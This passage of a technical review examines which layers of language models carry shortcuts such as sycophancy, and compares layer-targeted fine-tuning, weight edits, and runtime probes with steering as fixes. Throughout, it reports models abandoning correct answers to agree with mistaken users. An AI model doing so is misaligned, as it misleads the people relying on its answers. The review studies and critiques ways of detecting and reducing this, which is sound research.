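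Before the model settled on an answer, the leading option was often just a default. On the sentiment task, Pythia favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. A late switch to "negative" therefore looks like a correction if the review is negative, and like a shortcut overriding the right answer if the review is positive. In either case, the early lead for "positive" may have had nothing to do with the review.

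Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the second half of the network more directly. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-70B, mostly on ten GSM8K word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the following layers added, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens. But these layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for predicting the current token. The lens readings also began to approach the final output around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and does not produce intermediate results for further use.

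They also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. Their depth score is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by importance:

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, I_\ell}{\sum_\ell I_\ell},$$

where $I_\ell$ is how much skipping layer $\ell$ changes the later layers' work on future tokens. The score did not depend on the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or on the number of facts a question required the model to combine. However, the second half has almost no influence on future tokens, so this score would largely miss any extra late work on the current one. This may be why the result differs from that of Gupta and colleagues, who found that harder tokens become readable later. They measured when the current token appears, while the depth score measures where the model does work that it uses afterwards.

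These results imply that a late split between right and wrong answers would appear at the same layer whether the misleading cue took effect there or much earlier. Before answers become readable, runs with and without the cue both look undecided. After that, their readings must separate because the runs end in different answers. Evidence of a late override requires more, such as a correct answer that clearly leads and then falls behind on a measure that removes default preferences. GPT-J meets this condition on prompts with wrong labels, but the models in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiments do not.

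### Middle layers that favour the wrong answer

Late layers can also correct an error. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 278 pairs of texts. The two texts in a pair have opposite answers but differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the meaning. For example, one might say that entry is allowed and the other that it is not, with "yes" and "no" as the candidate answers. Deng measured the difference between the two candidates' logits for each text and subtracted one result from the other:

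$$D(\ell) = \left[\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_1) - \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_2)\right]_{\text{text } a} - \left[\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_1) - \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_2)\right]_{\text{text } b}.$$

The subtraction removes a default preference for one token, such as Pythia's for "positive". At the last layer, the sign of $D$ reflects the model's decision, which was correct at least 97% of the time. Between relative depths of 0.25 and 0.90, $D$ often had the opposite sign. Deng calls the largest such departure the wrong-dip.

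A real dip means that the changed word pushes the state in the wrong direction, perhaps through its associations with certain answers. A shortcut that ignored the word "not" would not produce a dip, because the network would process both texts alike and $D$ would be zero. Random variation can also produce small dips, because the measure takes the largest departure over many layers.

Deng therefore checked the result without the lens by copying states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong token. This causal test greatly changed the comparison between model families. For Llama-3, the lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the causal test only 0.023.

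The effect of instruction tuning on the causal dip varied with model size and family. In Qwen2.5, tuning made almost no difference at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but increased the dip by 0.140 at 3 billion and 0.182 at 32 billion. It increased the dip by 0.058 in Mistral-7B and reduced it by 0.028 in Llama-3-8B. The dip also varied with the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.16 for the original pairs and 0.47 for sentences that tested who did what to whom.

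To test whether late layers correct the error, Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but answers changed on 11.0% of the third of pairs with the largest dips and on none of the third with the smallest. For the sentences about who did what, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. Storing the weights at lower precision changed answers regardless of the size of the dip, so the pairs with large dips were not simply fragile in every way.

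Another temporary preference appears in *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), which counts how many attention heads in each layer match most strongly with each answer option. In a 28-layer model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, every head in the first layer matched most strongly with option A. At a relative depth of about 0.43, up to 25 of the 28 heads matched most strongly with "I don't know", whether or not the final answer was correct. Right and wrong answers differed in how far the heads agreed in the last third of the network. In this model, a wrong answer seems to involve a failure to settle on the right option more than a clear switch away from it.

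### Where reasoning itself sits

The idea that late shortcuts override reasoning also assumes that the reasoning happens earlier, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place reasoning in the middle layers. They studied five models, mainly Qwen3-8B. In one test, the models read sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A probe trained to identify the rules in one vocabulary transferred best to the other in the middle layers, where the words were harder to decode from the activations. Removing a layer's contribution also disturbed later layers most when the removed layer was in the middle.

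Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, instead place reasoning mainly in the last third of the network. They skipped single layers in models that process both images and text, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and a set of competition problems. Skipping late layers caused the most errors.

The two measures favour different layers. Zhang and colleagues' test measures how much a layer affects later layers, so the last layers, which have few or none after them, have little chance to score highly. Li and colleagues measure the effect on the final answer, so a layer that only writes out a finished result can look essential to reasoning. Csordás and colleagues found both effects in one network, where the second half had little influence on later layers but was important for the output. The tasks also differ. Recognising a four-word pattern takes one pass through the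 network, while solving a word problem in writing takes many, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, also favour deeper layers, but on weaker evidence. They compared 30 recall questions with 30 reasoning questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and concluded that layers 17 to 27 of 28 specialise in reasoning. But in their cross-validation, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently did so, while layers 17, 19 and 25 specialised in recall. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning performance by 14%, only about four questions out of 30. One of their sample questions states that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so a model could answer it by copying "Europe".

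### Three hypotheses

Networks often store or detect a shortcut's cue early, as expected if shortcuts need less processing than correct reasoning. GPT-2 processes the actor's name in its first layer, and the image network DeiT-Ti encodes a digit mostly in its first three blocks. But none of the causal entries in the table lies in the first quarter of the network. Direct recall in GPT-J may be an exception, since the model uses information about the first entity at the end of the prompt in very early layers. Cues that need more processing can be encoded later, as a person's gender is in the image networks.

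Another hypothesis is that shortcuts override correct reasoning in late layers. Most of the evidence for it comes from the layers where answers become readable, but correct answers also form late. Two models have measurements of both where the cue takes effect and where answers normally become readable. The cue takes effect about three layers earlier in Llama-3.1-8B and four in Qwen2.5-7B, so it is already influencing the late layers when they select an answer.

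Some shortcuts act late in the network. In Qwen2.5-72B, Agarwal and colleagues found that layers 75 and 78 of 80 push towards a minus sign whichever sign the model is writing, while layer 77 counteracts them when the model is writing a plus. Llama-3.3-70B selects a sign equally late, but its layer 79 strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. A layer's late position therefore doesn't show whether it adds a fixed bias or amplifies an earlier decision.

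The remaining hypothesis is that the depth depends on the cue and the model. It fits the table best, and the image networks also support it, because the depth at which they encoded a cue varied with both the image collection and the architecture. But in this form the hypothesis would fit almost any table. To be useful, it has to predict the depth for a given cue and model.

The baselines suggest more specifically that a cue from the prompt takes effect a few layers before the model's own answer layer. If so, distance to the answer layer would predict where the cue takes effect better than relative depth would. Csordás and colleagues provide some support for relative depth within a model family. When they trained linear maps between the states of a shallower and a deeper Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. Across families, however, answers to the same factual questions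 form at relative depths from 0.47 to 0.71.

A proper test would require researchers to predict the shortcut's layer in an unseen model before anyone measures it there. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance, and 23 of 29 held. But they had chosen the layers using other solutions from the same models, so they tested new cases without testing new networks. Khan and colleagues predicted the layers in advance for the name shortcut in Laya, but their prediction failed.

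Qwen2.5-7B could provide a fair test for sycophancy, because the table has only a lens reading of the user's opinion for that model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion enters at a relative depth of 0.38, about three layers before factual answers become readable. The same relative depth in Qwen would be layer 10 or 11 of 28. Factual answers become readable at layer 20 in Qwen, so the same three-layer gap would instead put the opinion's entry at about layer 17. Patching could distinguish these predictions even with an allowed error of two layers, if the experimenters fix the threshold for an effect beforehand.

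## Training aimed at chosen layers

Knowing which layers a shortcut depends on could help researchers remove it, even if they have to locate each shortcut separately in each model. Fine-tuning normally updates all of a network's weights, including those that support unrelated abilities. If the shortcut depends on a few layers, training only those layers should remove it and leave other abilities mostly intact. This approach should also need less data, because a network with fewer trainable weights is less likely to overfit a small set of examples.

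### Is the layer that matters the layer to train?

This plan assumes that a layer where patching works is also a good layer to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They added noise to the subject of each fact and measured how much restoring the original MLP states around each layer helped recover the right answer. Then they edited the MLP weights of a single layer to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this for other layers.

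Edits did not generally work better where patching had a larger effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

However, there was little variation to explain, because the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every tested layer except the last. It is safer to conclude that an edit at almost any layer can override a fact, regardless of where the network stores it. There is a similar mismatch between where probes can read information and where interventions work, since Genadi and colleagues could read sycophancy almost perfectly from states where steering had little effect.

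Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested location in fine-tuning. They identified the 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B that mattered most for a task and trained only those. For comparison, they trained 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP weights. On arithmetic, both versions did better than training all the weights, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Restricting the training helped, and it hardly mattered where. (Arithmetic is a weak test, though, because accuracy never rose above its level before training.)

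The researchers attribute this to the important components changing during training, which soon makes a map of the original model out of date. Attention components changed much more than MLPs. Training the components that were important after full fine-tuning gave much better results on arithmetic, but finding them requires doing the full fine-tuning first.

They found a similar contrast in unlearning, where the aim is to make a model lose an ability. On questions about hazardous biology, which depend mostly on MLPs, the error rate was 73.6% when they trained the located components and 71.6% when they trained random ones. On a pattern-copying task that depends mostly on attention, the rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. This is discouraging for efforts to reduce sycophancy this way, because the user's opinion reaches the answer through attention heads.

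Other work on unlearning gives more support for choosing layers. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its search for important modules with different random seeds, and more than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers each time. The search is fairly reliable for a fixed model, but this result does not show whether the important modules change during training. *TULIP* (2026) chooses a layer separately for each input, and adding this step to existing methods improved both forgetting and general ability. One of those methods had always intervened at the same layer, which preserved general ability but caused little forgetting because the layer was wrong for many inputs. If the layer where a shortcut acts also varies between inputs, training one fixed layer would miss many cases.

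### Three diagnoses in image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers developed several layer-aimed methods between 2022 and 2023, and each method assumes a different location for the fault.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* locates the shortcut's override of correct reasoning in the weights of the last layer. The method discards the last layer of a trained network and trains a new one on a small set of images in which the shortcut cue and the class are unrelated. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. The main measure, accuracy on the worst-performing group (such as waterbirds on land), rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

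In one experiment, a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of just 38.4%. On plain grey backgrounds that figure was 94%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

A new last layer can only use features that the earlier layers supply. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the right feature when a simple cue predicted the class perfectly and the right feature was much harder to learn. It also had a limited effect on a network's preference for texture over shape. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape on 21.4% of images where the two conflicted, and retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness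 to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. This remaining susceptibility fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the damage from a cue spreads over several blocks.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, argue that the right location depends on how the new data differ from the old. They fine-tuned one block at a time on a small set of new images and froze the rest:

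- For blurred or otherwise corrupted images, the first block worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average.
- For new subgroups of a class, such as different vegetables, a middle block worked best.
- For spurious correlations, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the last layer worked best.

The idea is that each change affects one stage of processing, so the other stages are already suitable. But Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing layers to the shortage of new data, and the advantage of tuning only the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as they added examples. They also tried choosing the block automatically from the size of its gradients, which could beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice.

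Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, place the fault in the early layers. They argue that simple features form there, spread through the network and prevent later layers from learning better ones. Their method attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the auxiliary network to predict the class from the features already available at that layer, without changing the main network.
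2. Freeze the auxiliary network and train the layers below it until it can no longer tell the classes apart.

The second step minimises a "forgetting loss",

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class $i$ out of $n$. The loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/n$. The relative gain was 3.2% on BAR, a collection of human actions with misleading backgrounds, and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks misclassify.

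Unlike last-layer retraining, the sieve can be used without knowing the cue. But it can also erase a simple feature that is the right one, so Tiwari and Shenoy use validation error to decide where to attach the auxiliary network and how strongly to erase features.

The sieve and last-layer retraining can both help with spurious correlations, although they act at opposite ends of the network. The sieve removes the cue early, which keeps it from reaching the final layer, while retraining the final layer gives more weight to the useful features. A repair that works at one depth is therefore weak evidence that the fault began there.

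### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, applied the idea to language models with a method called supervised pinpoint tuning. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Using path patching, they ranked attention heads by their direct effect on whether the reply begins with an apology. They then trained only the top-ranked heads, which in Llama-2-13B meant 64 heads, or about 4% of the total. The training examples showed the model defending correct answers and revising wrong ones.

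The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B as percentages. "Answers kept" is the share of initially correct answers that the model still gave after the challenge. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Training | Answers kept | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 top-ranked heads | 86.7 | 35.5 |
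| 64 random heads (mean of five draws) | 74.1 | – |
| LoRA | 79.7 | 37.9 |

Pinpoint tuning was at least as effective as training all the weights and did not harm arithmetic. Tuning randomly chosen heads produced 55 of the 68 points of improvement. The remaining 13 points are well beyond the spread between random draws (a standard deviation of 4.7), so ranking the heads did help. LoRA preserved arithmetic without any ranking, which suggests that limiting the size of the update matters more for preserving general ability than choosing which weights to update.

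The effect barely carried over to another form of sycophancy. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research where the user first states a view, agreement fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. The training examples were probably too narrow, since training all the weights on them lowered agreement only to 80.7%. Another reason could be that models use partly different heads for doubts and for stated opinions, as the helium experiments suggest.

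O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (*A Few Bad Neurons*, 2026) later applied pinpoint tuning to Gemma-2 models and again found almost no change on these questions. They proposed training about 3% of the MLP neurons instead. They chose these neurons by training a probe to recognise sycophantic replies from sparse autoencoder features, then tracing the probe's largest weights back to neurons. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's view.

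| Model and training | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untrained | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.8% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| Selected neurons | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 98.7% | 99.3% | 74.0% |
| Selected neurons | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |

O'Brien and colleagues write that sycophancy fell on all three sets, but in their figures it rose on politics, by 29 points in the smaller model. The values near 50% are ambiguous, because a model that had started to guess, or always chose the same letter, would score about the same as one that ignored the user's view. A test of general ability would help distinguish these cases. They also made no comparison with random neurons, which matters because neurons chosen by a different probe gave a similar pattern.

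### Editing one matrix without training

The weight surgery that Noël proposed in 2026 goes further and changes one MLP matrix in one layer, with no training at all. To choose the layer, Noël computes a signal-to-noise ratio for each one from the weights alone. The ratio reflects how clearly the strongest of the parts $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ that make up the matrix stands out from the rest. In outline, the edit then changes the strength of that part:

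$$W' = W + \alpha\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens the part and a positive one strengthens it. The size of $\alpha$ has to stay far below 1 divided by the signal-to-noise ratio (well under 0.2 for a ratio of 5), because larger edits start to damage other abilities.

This kind of compression produced the large falls in sycophancy described earlier. Noël reports that a single edit to Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. This is the most attractive result for layer-aimed methods because it suggests that sycophancy can be reduced without losing any ability. However, it comes from one model, and the models differed in how much compression they tolerated.

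Choosing the layer without any behavioural test avoids overfitting the choice to a set of sycophancy questions. The profile of the weights also correctly predicted the one failure that Noël reports, in Mistral-7B-v0.3. But the ratio contains no information about sycophancy, and it would select the same layer if the goal were to remove a preference for the last number mentioned. Evidence that the chosen part is specific to sycophancy therefore has to come from behaviour after the edit, including tests of unrelated shortcuts.

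### Training that ignores depth

Other methods change which examples the network learns from and leave the location to the training process. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, use gradients to recognise training examples that encourage a shortcut. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would move the weights. For each example $s$, they calculate two quantities:

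- $A(s)$ is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient on validation examples that follow the correct rule.
- $R(s)$ is the share of its gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning steps.

These give a shortcut score and a training weight. With the paper's settings,

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}.$$

An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ has a score of 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17, so it has a sixth of its normal influence. The method also removes parts of the gradients of suspicious examples before updating the network's weights.

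On three artificial tasks, ordinary training gave 19.4% accuracy when the shortcut contradicted the correct answer, and the new method gave 87.9%. Reweighting alone gave 40.1%, and altering the gradients alone gave 40.5%. However, the paper's table of settings lists 74.2% for what appears to be the same configuration as the 87.9%. The model had only four layers and 3.2 million parameters.

The comparison also favoured the new method because its 500 validation examples all followed the correct rule, while 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed the shortcut. None of the eleven competing methods trained directly on those 500 examples. Fine-tuning on them, or retraining the last layer on them, would show how much the gradient calculations add. Last-layer retraining also depends on a small set of examples in which the cue does not work, as did Khan and colleagues' training with misplaced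 names. Having such examples may matter more than knowing which layers to train.

Researchers may also want to know whether a shortcut needs treatment at all. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe for the task and another for the cue at every layer. The overlap between their directions, $w_c$ and $w_s$, is

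$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{|w_c^{\top} w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the network represents the cue separately from the task. A high value means changing the cue also moves the state along the task direction. Singh then fine-tuned two models with about 1 billion parameters, with and without a penalty on this overlap in the last layer. In the training data, the cue was right 99% of the time. The table shows accuracy when the cue was absent or uninformative.

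| Cue | Llama, ordinary | Llama, penalty | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Words shared by two sentences | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Singh concludes that treatment helps when the cue and the task are entangled, and that it helped little with the speaker label because that cue's entanglement was already near zero. The idea is plausible, but the numbers are hard to trust. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points and both declines are exactly 0.2, which would be very unlikely across separate training runs. The paper also labels its plots of other random seeds "illustrative".

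The proposed criterion also has problems. In the plotted training runs, Llama's entanglement was roughly between 0.09 and 0.15 for both shared words and the speaker label, but the penalty helped with only one. Despite the speaker label's low entanglement, Llama was still 14 points less accurate without the label than with it. Retraining on the examples it had got wrong reduced this gap to 11.9 points.

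### Tests for a layer-aimed method

The most informative control is to train the same number and type of components, chosen at random, over several draws. Pinpoint tuning did better than this control, but by much less than its headline result suggests. For Noël's edit, the equivalent controls would be to weaken the dominant part of matrices in other layers and to weaken random directions of the same strength in the chosen matrix.

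The comparison with full fine-tuning also has to be fair. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained the selected heads of Llama-2-13B for 240 steps and all its weights for 120, at the same initial learning rate. Full fine-tuning shifted the model's predictions on ordinary text about 18 times as much, even though it ran for half as many steps. Gentler full fine-tuning might have preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability, so the comparison should cover several learning rates and measure how much ability the model loses under each method for the same reduction in the shortcut. It should also include LoRA.

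Researchers should then test a form of the shortcut that the training examples did not include. After training a model not to give in to "Are you sure?", they could have the user state an opinion, describe a wrong answer without naming it, or quote other models that agree. Some of the users should be right, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Han and colleagues had low repair rates, which suggests that generalising from a few examples can be hard even when the location seems good.

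Finally, the shortcut may have moved to other parts of the network. After pinpoint tuning, Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated their patching and found that the five most influential heads had lost influence. The effect of head 39 in layer 16, for example, fell from 3.77% to 0.64%. To rule out that the shortcut had moved, researchers would also have to look for heads and MLPs that had gained influence, in all layers and at all relevant token positions. They should also make the correct information harder to use, because a shortcut can remain intact while a stronger signal outweighs it. This happened in the network that Khan and colleagues trained to resist misplaced names.

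## Monitoring and correcting chosen layers while a model runs

Training changes a network's behaviour on every input, including those where the shortcut does no harm. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the network's internal state as it runs, but only when a shortcut seems to be taking effect. This requires a monitor to detect the shortcut and a correction to remove its influence, and either can fail while the other works. In the earlier experiment on long chains of reasoning, for example, switching off harmful heads raised accuracy much more when the researchers supplied the exact positions of the errors, so weak detection greatly limited the benefit of the correction.

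### Choosing a layer to read and a layer to change

Researchers usually choose a layer for a monitor by training a probe at every layer and picking the layer whose probe is most accurate on new examples. Many then steer at the same layer, assuming that a signal is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They added a direction for an emotion, such as joy, to one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the model's output.

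| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Adding the joy direction at layer 27, Qwen's last layer and its best for reading, raised the joy score by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much, though the interval just includes zero. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap because they compare steering at four layers together (0.55) with steering at layer 27 alone.

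They suggest that steering needs both a readable signal and enough remaining layers to act on the change:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta)\,\times\,\max(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau).$$

Here $\text{probe}(\ell)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The idea is reasonable, but even with both thresholds fitted separately for each model, it missed MiniCPM's best steering layer by nine layers. The best steering layers all lie at relative depths of 0.47 to 0.71. Choosing a layer in that range does not guarantee that steering will work, because steering MiniCPM at four layers in and around it had almost no effect.

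A signal can also be easiest to read at a layer where changing it has little effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B plan research with partners whose expertise it had to infer from their writing. A probe identified the partner's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80 (79%, against 25% by chance). Inserting the difference between two levels at layer 8 closed only 1% of the gap in a reading at the last layer, compared with 86% at layer 36. Some of this rise is unavoidable because fewer layers remain to overwrite a later change. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is more informative, although it comes from one model and 28 dialogues.

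Probe accuracy sometimes gives no guidance on which layer to correct. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, because the tasks used different words, but steering had its largest effect at layer 5. Researchers therefore need to search for the layer to correct by changing each one and measuring the model's behaviour.

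### Sentences that commit a model to agreeing

Monitoring a model that reasons in text also requires choosing when to check it. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a mistaken user. They used school science questions that each model usually answered correctly without pressure. In each conversation, the user described a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. One user, for example, said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village before asking what happens at the edges of tectonic plates.

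To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \text{share correct before } s_k - \text{share correct after } s_k.$$

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5, a correct anchor if it is −0.5 or lower, and neutral otherwise. In the Llama-based model, 101 of 509 responses ended in agreement, and the researchers found 1,462 sycophantic anchors, which is surprisingly high. The share of correct completions can fall by 0.5 at most twice before it has to rise again, so about 14 anchors per sycophantic response would mean that the likely outcome repeatedly swung back and forth.

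They then trained probes on the state at the end of each sentence. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Layer | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Sycophantic anchor or neutral | Correct anchor or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28 of 32 | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 34 of 36 | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 of 28 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
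| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21 of 28 | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% |

Duszenko and colleagues contrast the 84.6% with the 64.0% and conclude that sycophancy leaves a stronger trace than correct reasoning, but these figures come from different kinds of comparison. When both comparisons include neutral sentences, the figures are 77.5% for sycophancy and 64.0% for correct reasoning, and in the other models the gap is only 3 to 6 points. The 77.5% is also closer to what a monitor would achieve in use, because most of the sentences it reads are neutral.

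The choice of layers is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers searched only the last quarter of each network, and both Qwen models did best at the earliest layer in that range, so an even earlier layer might work better. For Falcon, the paper gives the accuracy at layer 34 as 79.3% in one place and as chance level in another.

A second model predicted how strongly each state favoured the correct answer over the user's, measured as

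$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}.$$

In the tsunami conversation, this value fell from +5.4 to −2.4 in the single sentence where the model cited the destroyed village as a reason to agree. A small neural network explained 74% of the variance in the Llama-based model and 48–58% in the others. A linear model explained only 46% in the Llama-based model, so a linear probe would lose much of this information.

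The probes also provide evidence about whether the prompt alone determines agreement. Their accuracy rose from 55–68% at the last token of the prompt to 73–78% at the anchor. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that agreement can build up during reasoning, although the 68% accuracy in the smallest model suggests that the prompt already contains some of the signal.

### Steering when a score passes a threshold

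Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, combined a monitor with a correction. They had GPT-4o extract sycophantic and independent passages from a model's reasoning, and used these to train a probe and a steering direction at each layer. The system then works as follows:

1. After every third sentence-ending mark, average the states of the last five tokens at each monitored layer.
2. Convert each average $\bar h_\ell$ into a drift score between 0 and 1, $d_\ell = 1/(1 + e^{-(w_\ell^{\top}\bar h_\ell + b_\ell)})$, using the probe's weights $w_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$.
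3. If the highest score exceeds 0.5, set the steering strength to $\alpha_{\min} + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\,\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average score.
4. Push the states at the correction layers away from the sycophantic direction while the model continues writing.

| Model | Number of layers | Monitored layers | Corrected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 21–23 | 21–26 |
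| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 36 | 30–32 | 25–33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16–18 | 16–19 |

Hu and colleagues chose which layers to correct by how well the steering direction distinguished sycophantic text from other text. The layers where sycophancy is easiest to detect may not be the best ones to steer. The monitored layers are also among the corrected layers, so steering can lower the drift score directly, even if the reasoning hasn't improved.

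They tested four kinds of misleading cue with competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about moral scenarios. On the moral questions, the correction raised the Llama-based model's accuracy from 38.1% to 43.6% when a user suggested the wrong answer, and from 31.2% to 37.2% when the prompt contained a supposedly leaked answer. For the other two cues, the gains were 0.7 and 1.6 points. The accuracy of answers taken from the reasoning changed less, by −1.1 to +1.9 points.

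A method could be more accurate and still agree with users' wrong answers more often. On the mathematics problems with a user's suggestion, the three models averaged 43.8% correct with MONICA and 33.3% with a majority vote over five attempts, but they also chose the user's wrong answer more often with MONICA (13.7% against 4.6%). All the test prompts contained wrong cues, so the results do not show how many correct answers the steering would make wrong when a user is right or gives no opinion.

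### False alarms

How useful a monitor is depends on how often the shortcut occurs. At a threshold that flags 10% of stable problem families, Mishra and colleagues' probe for irrelevant details in physics problems missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and an irrelevant detail affects 100 of them. The monitor would catch about 29 of the 100 and raise about 90 false alarms among the other 900. About one in four of its 119 flags would be correct.

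In general, if a share $\pi$ of questions is affected, the monitor detects a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Affected questions per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 99 | 3% |
| 100 | 29 | 90 | 24% |
| 500 | 143 | 50 | 74% |

About half of the benchmark's families are sensitive, as in the last row, so the same monitor would look much better on the benchmark than in settings where the problem is rare.

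Even this weak monitor could make a risky correction worthwhile. Suppose the correction repairs half of the affected answers and spoils a tenth of the others. If 100 of 1,000 questions are affected, correcting every answer would repair 50 and spoil 90. Correcting only the flagged answers would repair about 14 and spoil 9, which turns a net loss into a small net gain.

### Stopping early

Correction methods differ in which layers they rely on. Early exit takes the answer from an intermediate layer, on the assumption that later layers make it worse. This assumption held on most datasets for GPT-J when the prompt contained wrong labels. When the labels were right, removing the late layers lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

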